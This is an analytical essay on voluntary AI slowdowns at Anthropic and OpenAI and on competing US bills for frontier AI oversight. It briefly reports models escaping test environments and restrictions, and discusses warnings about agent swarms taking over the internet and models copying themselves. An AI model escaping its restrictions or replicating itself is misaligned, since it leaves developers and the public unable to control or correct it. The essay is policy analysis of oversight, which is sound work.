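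Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and that this had pushed back some launches. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before he wrote this. The pause may have delayed those two models, unless it began after their release, in which case it had lasted at most three weeks when he announced it. Outsiders cannot calculate how long customers had to wait without a start date or the original launch dates.

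Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Unlike a delay in public release, the limit reduces the danger from a model inside the company. Amodei did not name the model in the passage that Johnson quotes.

The staff moves could have the longest-lasting effect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the earlier group came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models after training). How much this slows development depends on the size of those teams. Losing 150 people would slow a group of 500 much more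 than a group of 3,000. It also depends on whether Anthropic hires replacements, in which case the moves would add to safety work without taking much away from capability research.

Commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the pretraining delay, Archimedes asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that using the announcement as cover to keep racing would probably provoke a whistleblower. Roger Dearnaley pointed to the staff moves as a separate sacrifice.

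The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic did have a stronger unreleased model in November. From outside, a deliberate delay looks the same as a normal gap between training runs. Internal schedules from before the decision could distinguish them, as could records of how the chips were used during the six weeks. The METR researchers working inside Anthropic may be able to see this evidence, and a statement from them would be much stronger evidence than Amodei's essay alone.

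Anthropic decided to delay pretraining for six weeks, although its policy did not specifically promise this. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause alone, citing its rivals. The decision to delay shows that it thinks it can accept the risk of a limited pause without an agreement. An open-ended halt would be much riskier for a leading company than a pause of a few weeks, so its argument about rivals could still hold, but the decision suggests that Anthropic could promise short pauses in advance.

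### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

A company can slow its internal work without announcing it, so the public actions of the other large developers are incomplete evidence of what they have done. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) signed the White House Accord in September, but Microsoft did not. The accord commits companies to check their models more carefully but not to develop them more slowly.

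The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported Amodei's September call, but Google continued to update its Gemini models throughout the year, according to Rojas. Johnson includes Google and Meta among the companies whose models had escaped test environments by the end of the summer, so both had some of the same reasons for caution as OpenAI and Anthropic.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman also raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, however, were decisions about their own models, made at different times and for different reasons. They gave neither company any assurance that a rival would also slow down.

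### New models and new money

Customers saw little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November by GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which tracks and stops AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

Releases are an imperfect measure of pace because most of the work on a model comes before its launch. A company that stopped all training in September could still release finished models in November. But both companies had unreleased models in November that outperformed their public ones, and their published loss figures had been falling faster in 2026 than in earlier years. Those figures are too early to reflect Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run until January.

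In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power. The restriction was therefore not a safety measure.

Anthropic also raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and began trading on 19 November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The proceeds would pay for about two years of compute at the company's recent rate of nearly $40 billion a year, or about one year if spending kept growing fourfold annually. Raising money is consistent with calling for a slowdown, since safety research and monitoring also need chips, but it makes a voluntary limit harder to keep because shareholders will expect the company to turn the extra resources into sales.

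Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. Investors apparently did not expect it to do much damage, though other things may have affected the price that morning. Some safety researchers were critical of the company even before the announcement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that some researchers who broke with the company blame it for pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

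### How the steps compare with the proposals

The companies disclosed some of the costs below, and the others follow from the length of a pause. None includes an audited figure for lost revenue.

| Step | Promised beforehand? | Can an outsider confirm it? | What did it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Yes, though the framework called for a halt at Critical | The release date, but not the internal slowdown | Delayed research and extra monitoring |
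| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | No specific promise | Only with internal records | Two weeks for the models affected |
| OpenAI halts its top training and evaluation, September | No specific promise | Only with internal records | Eleven days, plus security work |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its framework requires safeguards before release | Yes, but not the reason | Delayed sales, with no figure |
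| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No specific promise | Embedded evaluators could check | At least six weeks, partly made up by other research |
| Anthropic pauses general release, autumn | No specific promise | Only partly, without the planned dates | Delayed sales, with no figure |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a model, autumn | No specific promise | Embedded evaluators could check | Less help from that model |
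| Anthropic moves staff, autumn | No specific promise | Embedded evaluators could check | The capability work of well over 100 people |

The embedded evaluators are the clearest case of Anthropic doing what Amodei proposed. He promised them in September, and Anthropic let them in the following month. Anthropic's pretraining delay also fits his idea of pacing. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that aren't safe enough than limit compute for AI research, because blocking them rewards companies for making their models safer. Anthropic has now applied a version of that rule to itself, but its 14-day waiting period falls well short of the one he wants the law to require.

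OpenAI's treatment of Astra resembles the part of its November proposal that would require sufficient safeguards before a company crosses a capability threshold. Nothing OpenAI did clearly matches the proposal's other principle, a limit on how far AI may surpass people. It halted work in September because a model had escaped its restrictions, not because it had decided that its models were capable enough for the time being, and it resumed once it trusted the new restrictions.

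During that halt, OpenAI also set itself a stricter standard for reinforcement learning. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A full safety case is an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework when training resumed three days later. By November it had introduced safety cases, but it still decided for itself whether to proceed.

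These steps are much smaller than some critics think necessary. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but this advocacy does not slow its own development. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, but says that at other times it does not.

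In January, Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin the postponed run. It could make that decision easier to check by publishing its standard beforehand and letting the embedded evaluators report whether the company has met it.

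## Should the limits be left to companies or set by law?

No outsider can overrule Anthropic if it starts its postponed training run in January, but several laws already punish companies that say one thing about safety and do another, even when what they said was a voluntary promise.

### When a promise already has legal force

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The statement doesn't have to be in a contract. For example, the FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' data.

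The FTC could bring the same kind of case against an AI company that falsely tells customers that outside experts test all its models. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because the FTC would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it. A company that openly changes a promise before it comes due has probably deceived nobody. The promise must also matter to customers, and someone who wants help with homework may not care when the developer would pause training.

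Enforcement can take years. The FTC usually obtains an order after a company's first deception, and large fines follow only if the company violates that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

The FTC is now examining AI companies under this law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The inquiry doesn't show that either company broke the law.

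Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the FTC has little to compare with a company's conduct if the company publishes no safety policy. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, removes that option for the largest developers. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model with over 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill.

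SB 53 makes a company's framework binding but lets the company write it. The company can also change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. The law does not forbid such a change.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if its own policy doesn't require this. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic is on course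 for $65 billion in annual revenue, which would make its maximum fine nearly $2 billion. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

The White House Accord specifies no penalty or enforcer. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. The FTC could still give the accord some legal force, because a signatory that falsely told customers it had hired an external auditor would risk a deception case.

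### Anthropic's draft and its main rival

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text does not name Anthropic, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), but Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, has since confirmed that it is Anthropic's. The bill was unfinished, with blanks for the size of the penalties.

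Its main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Both bills would put the Department of Commerce in charge and have outside evaluators assess the largest developers about every six months. Both also use California's definition of a catastrophe, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

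The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators to get a licence by proving their independence from the AI industry and explaining their methods. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the developer of the fault and been ignored. Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Companies would also choose and pay their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so evaluators would still be under pressure to offer such audits, but they could lose their licences for doing so.

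The bills differ most on how to stop a dangerous model. Under either bill, an evaluator that concluded a model was about to escape its developer's control would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Commerce Secretary order the company to stop developing or using the model, even internally, and the order would take effect on delivery. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but except to raise constitutional claims, it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, up to 45 days later.

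Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

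Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces Cimino's reply in full. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepts that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does. Anthropic has a concrete reason to fear abuse. In August a federal court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by designating the company a supply-chain risk, though an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

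Mowshowitz would rather take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. A wrongful order that stopped all sales for 45 days would cost a company with $65 billion in annual sales about $8 billion, though an order against one model would cost less. Acting before court review, as the FRONTIER Act does, seems better for dangers that could spread within days, but 45 days is a long time to keep a company out of court. Having a judge review the order within a week of its taking effect would preserve most of the speed and make political abuse harder.

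Both bills would override state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53, but not those on child safety. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce some of the federal rules, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

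Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call (2026) that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called that version the best federal framework yet but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) took a similar view of the revised bill.

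Anthropic's draft applies to models above 10^25 operations, a stricter threshold than the FRONTIER Act's 10^26, which Commerce could raise but not lower. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary's emergency power might not apply to them. Hashim also thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

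### Six weeks before the November principles

Anthropic's staff last edited the draft on 29 September, the day Amodei signed the White House Accord and two months before he published his five principles for legislation. The table compares all three proposals for law.

| | Anthropic's draft, September | FRONTIER Act, July | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Registered, paid by the developer | Licensed, paid by the developer | Auditors, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
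| Stopping a model | A court may block its release or use | The Commerce Secretary may stop its development or use | Government may block its training or release |
| State safety laws | Overridden in three areas | Overridden in three areas | States free to go further in most areas |
| Speed limits | None | None | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next |

Cimino said that the draft turned Anthropic's June proposals into legislative language, and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. This is a fair explanation for the missing speed limit, since Amodei had published his first essay on pacing only 17 days before the last edit. The explanation is less convincing for state laws. In June Anthropic had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (American Bazaar, 2026). Yet its draft would have overridden several state rules without letting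 Commerce set any standard for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft became law and its standards proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

Anthropic conceded part of this after the leak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino told critics the wording on state law was "not precise enough". He said a new version would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models.

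Neither bill has come close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, are working on a separate bill. In September, sources described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

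### The case for voluntary action

Companies can act much faster than Congress. Anthropic took 33 days to go from promising embedded evaluators to announcing the first team. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to write its licensing rules. Even if it licensed an evaluator that day, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks it more likely than not that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

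Companies also know more about their models than any regulator. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma in his June essay, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A company can try a 14-day waiting period, learn where researchers get around it, and revise the rule the next month.

These are good reasons to act before a law exists, but they don't show that a law is unnecessary. A company's ability to act quickly helps only if it chooses to act, and the company that most needs restraint may be the least willing. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Law need not always be slow. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no waiting period, so the Secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law. Congress could also put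 duties in the statute and let an agency update the tests, so that legislators would not have to predict every danger.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

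The arithmetic supports him if every company has to follow the same rules. An audit programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.03% of revenue at a company earning $65 billion, but 40% at one earning $50 million. The larger company could welcome the rule simply because it kept competitors out.

Anthropic says it wants to exempt small companies. According to 404 Media, Amodei has said the company did not support SB 53 until the bill excluded all but the biggest developers. Anthropic's own draft has a revenue threshold of $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and few startups are near those figures. Kahn says that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

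The exemptions address most of Sacks's objection, but not all of it. The FRONTIER Act includes the original training run when measuring a modified model, so a small business that adapted a very large open model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish safety reports, though it would not need a licensed evaluator. Legislators could fix this by counting only the computing operations the business adds. But safety advocates also worry about small, customised models because users can remove their safeguards, so a complete exemption would also carry risks.

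Exemptions for startups also don't address competition among the largest companies. A rule based on Anthropic's existing practices costs Anthropic less than it costs a rival that has to start from nothing. That is a reason for legislators to consult several companies and outside experts, but not enough to reject the rule, since the first company to adopt a good practice will usually spend the least to comply.

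### Should companies decide at all?

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to his part in setting the rules. The people who would bear the risk did not choose Amodei, and his company profits from going ahead. Karpf argues that letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake whatever its leaders intend. He also cites the view of Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, that the agency could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

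Karpf's concern applies to embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing of bank supervisors and work beside people who earn far more. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 would eventually apply for a job at the company, and might be reluctant to offend it in the meantime. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

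A law would reduce this weakness by stopping companies from expelling evaluators, but it would not close the gap in pay. Legislators could fund evaluators through a levy on developers and bar evaluators from joining a company for, say, two years after assessing it.

Cimino says Anthropic wrote its draft because policymakers wanted to see what its ideas would look like as a bill. Answering such a request is not improper, and the draft's provisions on automated research suggest that a developer can point out dangers legislators have missed. Amodei worries about political favouritism, and that risk is also a reason to keep some decisions away from officials.

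Karpf is right that companies should not make the final decision about risks to everyone else, but legislators can take advice from a company without adopting its bill. Congress could combine Obernolte and Trahan's rules on licensing and emergency orders with Anthropic's compute threshold, choosing in each case the stricter of the two proposals.

### Too weak for the danger

Many safety advocates want legal limits and think the companies' proposals fall far short. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. His company's draft would let a court act only when a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. By then it might be too late to stop a model that had copied itself or trained a less controllable successor. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law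 overriding state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

Part of this criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act too. The Secretary can use the emergency power only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, so the Secretary could not use it simply to make companies wait 60 days between generations. The act's ordinary safety standard requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If officials expected enormous medical benefits, that standard could permit a considerable chance of disaster.

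Cimino replies that the draft took its thresholds from California law, leaves the government's national security powers intact and does not include everything Anthropic wants. He agrees that it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may circulate a weaker bill than the one it wants, but he thinks this draft shows that Anthropic would settle for far too little. That seems a fair inference, since a company's first proposal is usually more ambitious than what it will accept.

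Some critics want a court to stop frontier development. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They argue that if the people who build a product say it might kill everyone, selling it and building a stronger version looks unfair to the public.

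The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a private group to sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that money an organisation spends responding to the practice can count. A judge would also have to decide how capable a model may be, without any statute on the subject. An order would bind only the five defendants and could let other developers catch up. Executives may also stop giving public warnings if those warnings become evidence against their companies.

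Amodei answers calls for a halt partly by arguing that careful developers can make the risks very small. That is a prediction about future safety work, and some of the people doing the work disagree. Madison Mills of Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

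### Telling sincerity from self-interest

A company's support for a rule is good evidence of sincerity only if a purely self-interested company would probably have opposed it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If 90% of each kind would support a rule that hurts rivals, the observer learns nothing from a company's support. But if 60% of sincere companies and only 10% of self-interested ones would support a rule that mainly hurts themselves, support raises the chance of sincerity to about 86%, and refusal lowers it to about 31%.

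Anthropic's record includes evidence both that its positions serve its own interests and that they don't. Its threshold of 10^25 operations would probably affect it more than most of its rivals. It also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, as Amodei wrote in an earlier statement, although the ban would have spared it those laws. But its draft would have made it harder for the government to stop one of its models. Its calls for everyone to slow down are weaker evidence either way, because a common pace would help keep Anthropic ahead.

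OpenAI has given outsiders less evidence to judge it by. It supports a limit on capability but hasn't given a number, and a self-interested company could take the same position. If OpenAI supported a binding limit at a loss of 0.74 on its own scale, it would have to hold back its unreleased November model, which has already passed that limit, at 0.732. Because this would hurt its business, supporting such a limit would be evidence that OpenAI isn't just acting out of self-interest.

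Legislators should judge each proposed rule mainly by its effects, because a company's motives don't determine whether the rule is good. Motives matter more when a rule leaves decisions to the company. Anthropic's revised draft will be a useful test of its motives. It could add licensed evaluators, a faster way to stop a model and a speed limit that covers internal use, all of which would restrict Anthropic itself. If it only fixes the wording on state law, critics will have more reason to think that Anthropic's business interests shaped the first draft.
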